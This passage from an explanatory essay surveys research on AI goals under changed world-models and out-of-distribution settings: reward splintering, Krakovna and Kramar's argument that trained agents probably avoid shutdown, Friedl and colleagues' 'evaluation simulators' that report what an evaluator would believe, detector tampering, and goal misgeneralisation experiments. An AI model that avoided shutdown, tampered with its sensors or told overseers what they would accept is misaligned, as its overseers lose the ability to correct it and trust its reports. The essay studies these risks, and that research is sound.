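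### Rescuing the goal

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests a default rule for these cases. If something you value turns out to consist of something else, you should value that in the same way. He imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Yudkowsky thinks they should recognise that the moving particles are the warmth, rather than conclude that warmth doesn't exist and that nothing they cared about does either. The motion still melts ice and passes from hotter things to colder ones, as heat always did, and a warm summer is still better than a cold winter.

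Heat is an easy case because it has one clear successor. If these people had also counted the heat of chilli peppers as warmth, they would discover that peppers and fireplaces are hot for different physical reasons. By default, both kinds of heat would keep their value. But the discovery might change their minds about the peppers, and the rule doesn't determine whether it should.

Sometimes the variable has no counterpart in the agent's new model of the world. For example, someone who believes that goodness is whatever God wants might stop believing in God. They could decide that nothing is good any more. They could look for whatever most resembles God and follow its commands. Or they could return to the moral feelings they had before they adopted the theory and try to make sense of those in a world without God. Yudkowsky accepts that all three options are consistent, but he finds the third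 the most appealing because the theory rested on a factual mistake.

An artificial agent may have no earlier feelings to return to. Yudkowsky compares this with aliens who are born with a sense that their Hive Queen knows everything and then begin to doubt it. They have never been without that belief, so they have to adapt it. They might obey a queen who merely knows a lot, or try to build one who knows more. The delivery robot would have to do something similar in a building without depots. If staff collected their parcels from lockers, the lockers would be a natural replacement. If nobody collected parcels at all, the robot might choose the front desk or the post room, though neither does what a depot did.

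Yudkowsky offers the rule as advice to people who are confused about their values. An agent that values particle motion and an agent that has stopped caring about warmth are both consistent, so neither has a reason to become like the other. The rule can therefore help designers decide what they want an agent to do, but it doesn't predict what the agent will do if they don't specify this.

### When a label stands for several things

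A successor can be hard to find because the old label stood for several things at once. Armstrong, who proposed the detonator scheme, and Rebecca Gorman argue that most descriptive labels refer to collections of features that usually occur together. They call it model splintering when concepts that work in one model of the world break down in another, and value splintering, or reward splintering, when this makes a goal or reward function invalid. For instance, an AI's reward might depend on detectors that measure the concentration of a gas in the atmosphere. The readings normally match the actual concentration, but they stop doing so if the AI tampers with the detectors.

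A model can splinter without affecting the reward. Imagine an AI that talks to customers and gets a reward of 1 when they click "happy" and 0 when they click "disappointed". Later it starts to notice smiles. In its training records, the customers who smiled are exactly those who clicked "happy", so the rewards fit

R = α × click + (1 - α) × smile

for any α between 0 and 1. The AI now has many versions of its reward, but they agree about every customer in the records. Then one customer smiles and leaves without clicking anything. The reward is 0 if only clicks count and 1 if only smiles do. Another customer is bored and clicks "happy" at random without smiling, and the two versions disagree again. At this point the reward itself has splintered.

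More generally, a reward splinters when two simple reward functions in the new model both reproduce the old rewards but give clearly different rewards in some new situation. The functions must be simple because we can always invent contrived ones, such as one that counts every diamond except one particular stone. No sharp line separates simple functions from contrived ones, so splintering is a matter of degree.

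Carbon-14 is so rare in nature that a diamond maximiser would get almost the same total whether or not it counted carbon-14 atoms. But an AI that could manufacture carbon-14 might find that making diamonds from it takes fewer resources. The two totals could then differ enormously, because the AI's own actions would have separated features that had always occurred together.

Splintering overlaps with decorrelation, but an agent's features can stop being correlated even if its model stays the same, as they did when the electrician connected the robot's lamp to the goods lift. The diamond maximiser has the opposite problem, because it now represents diamonds differently even though the diamonds themselves haven't changed.

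If an agent notices that its reward has splintered, it could hedge between the versions or ask its builders which one they meant. Asking can be complicated for a diamond maximiser, because its definition of a builder might also depend on carbon atoms.

### Utilities that attach to propositions

The diamond maximiser's difficulties arise because its utility function is defined over the most basic facts in its model. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a form of decision theory that doesn't need such facts. It assigns utilities directly to propositions the agent can consider, such as "there is a diamond in this box". Propositions about diamonds have the same status as propositions about quarks. When the agent learns about quarks, it can add new propositions and keep the old ones and their utilities.

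The utilities do have to fit together. For any propositions E and A,

U(E) = [U(E and A) × P(E and A) + U(E and not A) × P(E and not A)] / P(E).

Suppose E is "the box contains a diamond", with a utility of 8, and A is "the diamond consists of carbon-14". The agent thinks there is a 20% chance that a diamond in the box would be a carbon-14 one. It could give both kinds of diamond a utility of 8. It could also give carbon-14 diamonds 0 and ordinary ones 10, which satisfies the equation too, because 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8. The agent can therefore keep valuing diamonds after it learns about neutrons, but the theory doesn't determine whether it should value carbon-14 diamonds.

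This approach also allows some goals that are difficult to express as a computable function of complete worlds. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses a button and -10 if it never does. No program can confirm that the button stays unpressed forever, because it would have to check infinitely many days. But the agent can assign a probability to ever pressing the button, and update that probability without evaluating a complete world. If the probability starts at one half, the expected utility is 0. If it falls to one third after a day without a press, the expected utility falls to about -3.3.

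A good objection is that none of this requires us to give up utility functions. An agent could have a utility function over everyday objects and use particle physics only to predict how those objects will behave. This would avoid the problem just as well, as long as the everyday description continued to apply. Critics also point out that Jeffrey and Bolker's framework doesn't explain where an agent's propositions come from or how observations should change their utilities. And it offers little help when the agent becomes certain that a proposition E is false, because P(E) is then zero and the equation no longer constrains U(E). An example is someone who valued a particular god and no longer thinks that god exists.

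### Paralysis or a strange goal

The wiki entry *Ontological crisis* lists several possible outcomes for an advanced AI. It might continue to use its old goals, which could be an existential risk in the worst case. It might lose all ability to understand the world and so pose no threat. Or it might revise its preferences and behave in very unfriendly ways. We can't rely on the second outcome.

One argument for expecting incoherent behaviour starts from how hard it is to write a utility function by hand. If the utility of an agent meant to make as many paperclips as possible depends on what it sees, the agent may spend its time looking at paperclips, and a new camera could break its goal. If its utility depends on its internal model, the builders have to know in advance how a more capable future system will represent paperclips. They will therefore probably have to train a reward model, a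 network that learns from examples to predict how good a situation is. But a planner that searches for the highest score will tend to find unusual situations that the reward model wrongly rates very highly. According to this argument, the agent's plans would then follow the noise in its reward model, and its behaviour would become incoherent. The quality of the reward model would limit how much the agent could achieve.

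The main reply is that an agent can coherently maximise a broken utility function. For example, if a learned goal degenerated until it depended only on the agent's sensor readings, an ideal agent would consistently pursue high readings and could do so indefinitely. Some utility functions might change so abruptly between similar situations that the agent kept switching plans, but they don't all have to change this way.

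I think the reply is right about ideal agents, and a small change to the delivery robot shows why.

The robot's network scores each route from a list of numbers, one of which is 1 when the route ends at a depot. After an update to the mapping software, that number is 1 when the route ends at a lift instead. The network still scores every route, because it produces an output for any list of the right length. A robot that maximises this score will deliver every parcel to a lift, promptly and undamaged. Its builders would call this nonsense, but a visitor would probably conclude that the robot's goal was to deliver parcels to lifts.

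Other changes would produce different failures. If the software assigned the numbers differently every few minutes, the robot might carry a parcel halfway to a lift and then turn back. If the number were always 0, all routes might score the same. If the robot ran an ordinary program that looked up the word "depot" on its map, the program might report an error and stop. The robot would then be paralysed, but only because its programmers had made the program stop when an entry was missing.

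The sensor-reading example shows that a broken goal can lead to coherent behaviour, but not how often this would happen in trained systems. Both sides argue from how planners and reward models work in general, and neither offers an experiment in which an agent's representation changes while its learned goal stays fixed. The outcome would also depend on the agent's model of the world. If the update that turned depots into lifts also scrambled the robot's map of the corridors, the robot would rank the lifts highest but be unable to find one.

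## What can be predicted outside the training distribution

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made an argument about where a network's intelligence comes from that seems to suggest that trained networks lose their competence along with their intended goal. If they always did, an observer could at least predict that they would fail clumsily in unfamiliar situations, like the robot that ranks the lifts highest but cannot find one.

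### Machinery that training exercises

Christiano's argument, which the forum question *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* quotes, is about malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence to do something actively bad. It has four steps:

1. A malign failure requires intelligent behaviour.
2. Gradient descent, the usual training method, makes a network intelligent by adjusting its parameters little by little to improve its performance on the training examples.
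3. If part of the network never or very rarely does anything on those examples, gradient descent cannot make that part intelligent.
4. A malign failure must therefore use parts of the network that were active in training, under new conditions that make them behave badly.

A small calculation shows why the third step is plausible. Suppose part of the delivery robot's network computes a number h(x) from the input x, and h(x) affects the robot's movements only through the product g(x) × h(x), where the gate g(x) is 1 when the lamp is green and 0 when it is red or blue. If w is a parameter of h, the derivative of the output with respect to w is g(x) × ∂h/∂w, which is zero on every training run because the lamp is never green. Gradient descent therefore leaves w at its random starting value. When the lamp first turns green, the gate opens and h contributes noise. Any clever behavior under a green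 lamp must come from parts of the network that also worked under red and blue ones.

The person who asked the forum question drew a stronger claim from this, the "Aligned or Benign Conjecture". The conjecture is that an agent trained with an aligned loss function (a measure of error that correctly reflects what its designers want) won't act intelligently in situations too far out of distribution for it to be aligned. The asker thought that whether this is true probably depends on context.

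The conjecture depends on the premise that the machinery that makes the agent competent stops working no later than the machinery that makes it aligned, which Christiano's argument doesn't include. The asker already saw how the premise could fail, because a situation can be new to an agent as a whole without being new to each of its components. For example, an agent fighting in an army might defect to the other side and keep its fighting skills.

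The same can happen to the delivery robot. Suppose that in training the packing tape always had the same colour as the lamp. One part of the network uses the colours of the lamp and the tape to choose a depot, and another part plans a route to that depot. At deployment, the robot encounters a red lamp and blue tape. The part that chooses has never received this combination, so its choice is hard to predict. But the planner still receives "red depot" or "blue depot", as it did on thousands of training runs, so the robot arrives on time at one of them.

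In the discussion under the question, one reader accepted that all working machinery must run in training and that it does in some sense the same thing at deployment. The reader still firmly rejected the conjecture, because the same machinery might aim at another goal in a new situation, or at nothing related to the loss function. Another reader pointed out that a trained model relies on many abstractions, and that the ones behind its alignment may fail before the ones behind its capabilities. In the robot's case, route planning relies on the corridors staying where they are, while the choice of depot relies on the lamp matching the order, a match that an electrician can break by changing one wire.

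Experiments have refuted the conjecture as a general claim. Shah and colleagues found agents that competently pursued a wrong goal although the designers had specified the right one. Agents trained on the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level, ran skilfully past the coin when researchers moved it. The conjecture can still hold for particular changes. When Shah and colleagues turned their sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, it lost both its goal and its competence. To predict which kind of failure will occur, an observer has to know which of the agent's abstractions the change will break.

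### Predicting behaviour without knowing the goal

An agent that remains competent might pursue any of many goals, but some actions are useful for most of them. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) uses this idea to predict whether a trained agent would accept a shutdown in a new situation.

Krakovna and Kramar represent a goal as a list of rewards, one for each state of the environment. The training-compatible goal set contains every list that makes the trained agent's action in each training state the best available. These goals can differ in any way about states that training never visited. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns one of them at random, with each equally likely.

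Suppose the robot's owners move it to a new building, where it starts in the entrance hall. It can accept a shutdown, which takes it to an off state, or it can enter one of four rooms and stay there indefinitely. In a room, the robot receives that room's reward at every step, and each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Staying in a room forever is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10 times the room's reward, while the robot receives the off state's reward only once.

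One possible goal assigns a reward of 30 to the off state and rewards of 1, 1, 2 and 2 to the rooms. The best room yields 20 in total, so the robot accepts the shutdown. Swapping the rewards of the off state and the first room makes the first room yield 300 in total and the off state 1, so the robot avoids the shutdown. The robot never visited these places in training, so both goals fit the training equally well.

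The same exchange works with each of the other three rooms and gives a different goal each time, because the 30 ends up in a different room. Every goal that favours shutdown therefore has at least four counterparts that oppose shutdown. No two goals share a counterpart, so at least four fifths of the goals with a preference lead the robot to avoid shutdown. With n places that the agent can revisit often enough, this minimum fraction is n/(n + 1), which approaches 1 as n grows.

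Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind this result:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- The goal is a random member of the training-compatible set.
- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The agent gives enough weight to later rewards.
- The agent cannot get from the new situation to any state that it visited in training.

The assumption about negative rewards matters because, when rewards are negative, swapping the off state's value with a room's reward may not reverse the robot's preference. If the off state is worth -1 and each room gives a reward of -0.5 at every step, staying on gives a total reward of -5, so the robot prefers to shut down. After the swap, one room gives -1 per step and the off state is worth -0.5, and the robot still prefers to shut down.

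The result also may not apply to a goal whose object is absent. If the robot values only deliveries to depots and the new building has none, every room and the off state may be worth 0 to it. In that case, the robot has no reason to avoid or seek a shutdown. Such goals are extremely rare in a random draw, but a robot that has learned to value depots could easily have one.

A weakness of the random draw is that it gives a low probability to the behavior experimenters have observed. The training-compatible set contains a goal for every way of distributing rewards over the new building, and in nearly all of them the rewards there have nothing to do with lamps or parcels. A robot with a randomly chosen goal would probably deliver nothing in the new building, however closely it resembled the old one. Trained agents tend to behave in a more orderly way, as the CoinRun agents did when they kept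 running to the end of the level.

One defence of the result is that Krakovna and Kramar set out to predict only whether the agent avoids shutdown, which is much less than predicting where it goes. A goal similar to the one in training may well favour staying on too, since the robot can't deliver parcels when it is off. But this defence relies on an assumption about what the robot probably learned to value, and the figure of four fifths no longer follows from that assumption.

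### Two models that fit the same patients

Krakovna and Kramar treat the agent's goal as unknown and its environment as known. Bellot and colleagues instead assume that an observer knows the agent's goal, and ask how far the agent's past behaviour reveals what it believes about the world.

A structural causal model represents the agent's beliefs as a set of variables and rules, in which each variable's value depends on some of the others and on hidden factors. To model an intervention that fixes a variable, we replace its rule with a constant and leave the other rules alone. The agent need not contain anything that looks like such a model, as long as it acts as if it had one. It chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to the model, where utility Y lies between 0 and 1.

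An agent is grounded in an environment when it has correct beliefs about the consequences of each of its decisions there. In symbols, P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d, where V is the set of all variables, P̂ is the agent's probabilities and P is the true ones. Competent agents that have tried every decision many times might come close to this.

The medical AI described earlier chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Its patients fall into five equally common groups, which neither the AI nor the observer can see. Z is the patient's blood pressure, which takes one of two levels, and Y is 1 if the patient does well. These are the outcomes in training:

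| Group | Z | Y under treatment 0 | Y under treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Treatment 1 works for three groups and treatment 0 for two, so the AI prescribes treatment 1. For the new patients, the second drug fixes Z at 1. The AI's two possible models of the world, called M and N here, both produce the training table exactly but make these predictions once Z is fixed:

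| Group | Model M, treatment 0 | Model M, treatment 1 | Model N, treatment 0 | Model N, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI with model M prescribes treatment 1, because it expects treatment 1 to help 80% of patients and treatment 0 to help 20%. An AI with model N prescribes treatment 0, because it expects treatment 0 to help 80% and treatment 1 to help 40%. The models agree about groups 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was at level 1 anyway, so the second drug changes nothing for them. The models disagree about groups 2, 3 and 5. Nobody observed in training how those patients would respond with Z at 1, and more records of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement.

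### What an observer can rule out

An observer who can't tell which model an agent has may still be able to rule out a decision, because it is bad under every model that fits the data. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision in this way, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

To rule out decision b, the observer needs an alternative a that the agent would prefer under every model compatible with the data. Theorem 1 in their paper gives the exact condition for a grounded agent, when an intervention fixes some variables at the value z and the agent also observes information c:

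[E_a(Y | c, z) × P_a(c, z)] / [P_a(c, z) + 1 - P_a(z)] - [E_b(Y | c, z) × P_b(c, z) + 1 - P_b(z)] / [P_b(c, z) + 1 - P_b(z)] > 0.

Here P_a(z) is the probability that z occurred in training when the agent chose a, P_a(c, z) is the probability that c and z occurred together, and E_a(Y | c, z) is the average utility in those cases. An observer can estimate all of these from training records. The left side is the smallest advantage of a over b across all compatible models.

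The denominators are there because the intervention may change how often the agent sees c. The medical AI sees no such information, so both denominators are 1. Since Y is either 0 or 1 in this example, the condition shrinks to

P_a(z, Y = 1) + P_b(z, Y = 0) - 1 > 0.

Among training patients, the probability that Z was 1 and treatment 1 succeeded was 0.4 (groups 1 and 4), and the probability that Z was 1 and treatment 0 failed was 0.2 (group 1). The smallest possible advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is therefore 0.4 + 0.2 - 1 = -0.4. The probability that Z was 1 and treatment 0 succeeded was 0.2, and treatment 1 never failed when Z was 1, so the smallest possible advantage of treatment 0 over treatment 1 is 0.2 + 0 - 1 = -0.8. Both numbers are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

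The proof divides the patients in the same way. Where z occurred naturally, fixing it changes nothing, so the agent's beliefs must match the records. Everywhere else, we know only that utility lies between 0 and 1. In the worst case for a, it always yields 0 there and b always yields 1. Treatment 1 then has a success rate of 0.4, and treatment 0 has one of 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The difference is the -0.4 we found earlier, and model N is this worst case. Bellot and colleagues show how to build such a model for any set of records, so the condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

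The shorter condition can hold only if z was common in training. P_a(z, Y = 1) can't exceed P_a(z), and P_b(z, Y = 0) can't exceed P_b(z). If z is equally likely under both decisions, the two joint probabilities can therefore sum to more than 1 only when z occurred in more than half of the training cases. Suppose treatment 1 succeeds in 80% of patients with Z = 1 and treatment 0 fails in 80% of them. If a fraction p of patients had Z = 1, the condition becomes 0.8p + 0.8p - 1 > 0, so the observer can rule out treatment 0 only if p is above 0.625.

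The delivery robot can serve as an example of partial success. Suppose that the red depot placed seven in ten of its training orders and that the switch then jams on red. The robot's utility depends on serving the orders, and it knows about the jam. On a scale from 0 to 1, the right depot is worth 1, the wrong one 0 and the central depot 0.8. The training log includes enough exploratory deliveries to show the results of going to each depot under each colour. The log fixes the robot's beliefs about the 70% of runs on which the lamp would have been red anyway, and leaves the other 30% open:

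| Delivery to | Lowest possible expected utility | Highest possible expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Red depot | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Central depot | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Blue depot | 0 | 0.3 |

An observer can rule out the blue depot because its best case is below the red depot's worst case. The ranges for the red and central depots overlap, so the observer can't tell which of those two the robot will choose. The robot is therefore weakly predictable but not strongly predictable. If the red and blue depots had ordered equally often, the red depot's worst case and the blue depot's best case would both have been 0.5, and the observer could not have ruled out any of the three depots.

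### A value that never occurred

Now suppose that the lamp jams on green, which it never showed in training. Then P_a(z) and P_b(z) are 0, and so are P_a(c, z) and P_b(c, z), because c can't have occurred together with something that never happened. The left side of Theorem 1 becomes

0 / (0 + 1 - 0) - (0 + 1 - 0) / (0 + 1 - 0) = 0 - 1 = -1.

Utility lies between 0 and 1, so no decision can be worse than another by more than 1. The records therefore place no further limit on how much better the agent might consider b than a. The calculation is the same for every pair of decisions, so an observer cannot rule out any decision. Bellot and colleagues assume that every combination of values has some positive probability in the data, so their theorem covers this case only as a limiting case. But the left side approaches -1 as z becomes rarer, so the observer would be hardly better off if the lamp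 had turned green once in a million runs.

A dark lamp gives the same result if it never went dark in training. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which an ideal robot with a dark lamp took every parcel to the central depot, because that calculation used the robot's own probabilities, including its belief that a burnt-out bulb has no effect on who orders what. An observer with only the log can't know that the robot believes this. The log fits equally well with a robot that takes a dark lamp as a sign that the red depot has closed, and this robot would deliver to the blue one.

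### Adding and removing assumptions

An observer may know less than Theorem 1 requires, or more. Bellot and colleagues recalculated the medical example under several weaker assumptions. In each case, the numbers are lower bounds on how much better the AI might consider one treatment than the other:

| Assumption | Treatment 1 over treatment 0 | Treatment 0 over treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's beliefs about training are exactly right, and Z is fixed at 1 | -0.4 | -0.8 |
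| Its beliefs about training may be off by up to 0.1 | -0.55 | -0.88 |
| It pursues a proxy that is 1 in at least 90% of cases where Y is 1 | -0.64 | -0.82 |
| Z is 1 for 90% of new patients, for unknown reasons | -0.55 | -1 |
| Something about Z has changed, and nobody knows what | -1 | -1 |

The error of 0.1 is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the AI and the true distribution assign to any event. In the row on proxies, the AI has learned its own idea of a healthy patient, which usually agrees with the measure its designers chose. If the observer knew nothing about how the two were related, both bounds would fall to -1.

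The fourth row describes a move from mostly young patients, of whom 40% had Z = 1, to an older population. The observer can measure the new patients' blood pressure but doesn't know what causes the difference. The last row follows from a general theorem. If the AI learns only that some variable now works differently, an observer can't rule out any decision, however much past behaviour they have seen.

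Other information, such as data from several environments, can tighten the bounds. Suppose a change will fix both the lamp and the colour of the tape, and the builders once ran an experiment that fixed only the lamp. For the bounds to be tight, only the tape's new colour has to be common in the records of that experiment, whereas in ordinary training both new values would have to occur together often. Bellot and colleagues prove that bounds from several environments are never looser than those from one.

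Knowledge of causes also helps with prediction. The medical AI is hard to predict because a hidden factor, the patient's group, affects both blood pressure and recovery. If no hidden factor affected both, the training patients with Z = 1 would be representative of everyone. An AI that knew this would choose treatment 1, which succeeded in all of those patients, over treatment 0, which succeeded in half. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds still improve under the weaker assumption that no hidden factor affects both among patients who share some further observed feature.

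All of these results assume unlimited data and agents that at least approximately maximise expected utility in a world without feedback loops. A robot that acts only on reflexes might be easier to predict than the theorem allows, because it would respond to a familiar stimulus as it did before. It might also do something that every grounded utility maximiser would avoid.

### When the goal is unknown too

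Theorem 1 assumes the agent's utility is known, and the version with a proxy still requires the proxy to be statistically related to the intended goal. Friedl and colleagues drop this requirement and ask which goal an agent with a correct model of its environment will have learned.

Their argument builds on ambiguous training environments like the delivery robot's, where two utility functions make the same policies optimal. The ambiguity is harmless if the two functions also agree outside the training distribution. They define a utility function Ũ as substantially divergent from U if, under some distribution, every policy that maximises Ũ scores very badly by U, though they don't specify how badly.

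In the delivery robot's case, U could reward serving the orders and Ũ could reward going to the depot of the lamp's colour. If someone crosses the wires, so that the lamp shows red for blue orders and blue for red ones, the two utility functions diverge substantially. A robot that maximises Ũ follows the lamp and never serves an order, even though it knows the wires are crossed and could easily serve every order.

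Friedl and colleagues first prove a general lemma about training procedures that may output any agent whose policies are optimal in training. If the training environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, such a procedure may produce an agent that pursues Ũ in new situations. The proof considers an agent that maximises Ũ everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, this agent's policies in training are also optimal for U, so the procedure may output it. However, the agent scores very badly by U on at least one distribution outside training.

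Friedl and colleagues then apply the lemma to honesty. In one example, an AI is trained to predict whether code is correct, using examples labelled by a human engineer. The designers want the AI to report what it believes about the code, but it might learn to predict the engineer's label instead. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator.

Suppose the engineer always overlooks one kind of bug. If code with this bug is in the training set, the engineer labels it "correct", and the AI gets more reward for agreeing than for reporting the bug. Theorem 5.1 in their paper shows that when the evaluator makes mistakes like this, which the agent can learn to anticipate, every agent that is optimal in training is an evaluation simulator.

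The designers might respond by removing all code with that bug, so that every remaining label is right. An honest AI and an evaluation simulator would then earn the same reward in training, and give opposite answers only when a user later submits code with the bug. Failure is no longer certain, but it is still possible by Theorem 5.2, the impossibility result. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, a procedure that is indifferent between agents with optimal training behaviour may produce the evaluation simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes elsewhere.

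The theorem depends on the training procedure being indifferent between two agents, which means that, for all its developers know, it might output either. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it does not make dishonesty likely. If networks tend to learn simpler goals first, for example, and honesty is the simpler goal, then honest agents might be the usual outcome. But the engineer's habits might instead be easier to learn than the truth about code. Krakovna and Kramar got a probability out of a similar ambiguity only by assuming a uniform draw, which Friedl and colleagues do not assume.

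The idealised agents respond optimally to every possible change in the environment, which no real network does. This idealisation isolates the part of the problem that would remain if agents became more capable. It doesn't exaggerate the problem, because a less capable agent might fail in many other ways too.

### Evidence from beyond behaviour

The two theorems limit people who can see only an agent's behavior. Bellot and colleagues' observer has records of decisions and their results, and Friedl and colleagues' developers can only reward answers. Someone who could read the agent's beliefs or goal from its network would not face the same limits. In the medical case, they would only need to find out whether the AI expects treatment 0 to help 20% or 80% of patients once Z is fixed at 1.

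Researchers could look in the delivery robot's network for separate representations of the lamp's colour and of the depot that placed the order. The two always matched in training, but a network that also used the tape might compute them separately. They could then change one representation while the robot was running and see whether the robot's route changed. If they found only a representation of the lamp's colour, they would have good reason to expect the robot to follow the lamp after the wires were crossed.

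Christiano's argument gives some grounds for optimism about this, although the conjecture drawn from it fails. If intelligent misbehaviour must use machinery that runs in training, researchers can examine that machinery before deployment. The reader who rejected the conjecture made the same point, but saw very little hope of finding an arbitrary backdoor (a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers) before anyone had seen an example of the trigger.

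Researchers who found a dangerous mechanism would still have to remove it. In a passage quoted in the notes *low vs high stakes alignment*, Christiano suggests constructing inputs that provoke the failure and training the model on them, but he warns that this puts much more strain on the methods for understanding the network. Friedl and colleagues also hope these methods could provide feedback during training. The reward would then depend on more than behaviour, so their theorem would no longer apply in its present form.

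Bellot and colleagues leave an AI's descriptions of its future actions out of their analysis, because they may not match what it does. Friedl and colleagues' result makes this worry more precise. Suppose the builders train a robot to answer questions such as "Where would you take a parcel if the lamp went dark?" They can reward correct answers only in situations they can check, so the robot might learn to give whichever answer the builders would believe.

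Behaviour becomes more informative when developers vary the conditions. If they switch off the lamp on a tenth of the training runs, the agent will already have encountered darkness before deployment, and runs with crossed wires would distinguish the goal of serving orders from the goal of following the lamp. Each such test removes one ambiguity that somebody anticipated. Predictions about other changes have to rest on the network's internals or on knowledge of which goals training tends to produce. Developers can gain that knowledge by training many agents, changing the goal variable afterwards and recording what the agents do.

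## Reinforcement-learning agents whose goal object or cue is moved or removed

In reinforcement learning, an agent starts with random behaviour, and training strengthens whatever earns reward. Small video games suit experiments on these agents because a researcher can train one in a day or two, move one object and record thousands of runs. Langosco and colleagues published the first experiments designed to produce goal misgeneralisation in such agents. They needed to distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that had stopped working.

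### When an observer may ascribe a goal

Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes through its environment. One treats it as goal-directed, with some reward function R that it tends to maximise. The other treats it as a device, a fixed rule that assigns an action to each observation. The observer knows neither the reward function nor the rule, so each explanation averages over many candidates:

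p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) × η_dev(d)

η is the observer's prior probability for each candidate. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average over its paths there. The observer can then use Bayes' rule to find which reward functions best fit the paths.

The researchers tested the definition on a 20 × 20 grid, using paths generated by simple hand-written rules. Some paths led straight to the square where the goal used to be. Others wandered at random until they met a memorised route and then followed it. The calculated probability that a path came from a goal-directed agent was 0.9999 for the first kind and 0.07 for the second, so the definition sorts clear cases correctly. But it requires a list of possible goals and rules, and the computation quickly becomes intractable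 in larger environments. In the video games, the researchers inferred the agents' goals from the agents' behaviour.

Shah and colleagues' definition also covers systems trained without rewards. They count a model as capable of a task in some setting if tuning it to perform the task well there would take little training compared with learning the task from scratch. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in a new setting, a model is capable of the intended task but doesn't perform it, and its behaviour performs some other task well. The capability condition, which the other definition lacks, excludes an agent that pursues something else only because it has lost the ability to do what its designers wanted.

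This difference matters when the goal object is gone. If someone deletes the only coin from a level, no agent can collect it, so nothing an agent does there counts as goal misgeneralisation in Shah and colleagues' sense. Under the definition with agents and devices, every agent in that level earns little reward, so whether its behaviour counts depends only on the comparison of the two probabilities. We can't learn anything about the agent from its low reward there, so we have to look at where it goes.

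### Moving the coin and the cheese

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 when it reaches a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents ran past the coin when the researchers moved it.

These agents might have learned to move right or to reach the wall. Their network had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and helps to train the actor. In 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. This suggests that the agents' goal was to reach the wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent passed through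 and kept moving right in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall, although the critic gave its highest value to the spot just before the wall.

The actor and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, and these substitutes had always led to the same actions in training. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have expected it to stop at the wall. Looking inside a network can reveal more than its behaviour does, but the part that seems to represent a goal may not control the agent.

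Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a version of this test with simpler mazes.

### Keys, monsters and trees

An agent can also fail when everything it learned to pursue is still present. In Langosco and colleagues' keys-and-chests game, each key opens one chest, and only opening a chest earns reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent could earn high reward by collecting every key it saw. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Some agents spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the icons in the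 corner of the screen that show which keys they are carrying.

The researchers suggest that keys were easier to learn about than chests because keys gave more frequent signs of progress. They expect agents to learn such a proxy when it is correlated with the intended goal in training and is either simpler than that goal or gives more frequent feedback.

Shah and colleagues studied a case in which an agent's shields destroy the monsters that make collecting shields useful. A 14 × 14 grid starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple and −1 when a monster catches it, unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the monster and the shield disappear. Picking up a shield gives no reward. The best strategy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone.

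Some agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and were tested on 200-step episodes. In the longer episodes, they often destroyed every monster. They then kept collecting shields and ate fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Their behaviour was somewhere between always preferring shields and preferring them only when there were monsters. Training contained information that could have distinguished these goals, since the agents earned reward for apples and never for shields. But an agent that always preferred shields could still do well in 25 steps.

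In another of their grids, the agent could destroy its own goal object. It received a reward of 1 for each tree it chopped down, and new trees grew faster when more were standing. The chance of a new tree was about 9% with one tree left and one in a million with none. The agent kept learning while it worked. At first it chopped so badly that getting better always increased its reward, so chopping sustainably and chopping as fast as possible were in practice the same goal. Once it became competent, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time. It eventually learned to leave the trees alone when few remained. In a version where no tree could grow once all were gone, it never recovered.

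### A guide that misleads

The sphere-visiting agent shows that an agent can handle a missing cue but fail when the same cue is false. Its cue was an expert partner that sometimes vanished partway through a training episode, so the agent learned to memorise the order of the spheres and continue alone.

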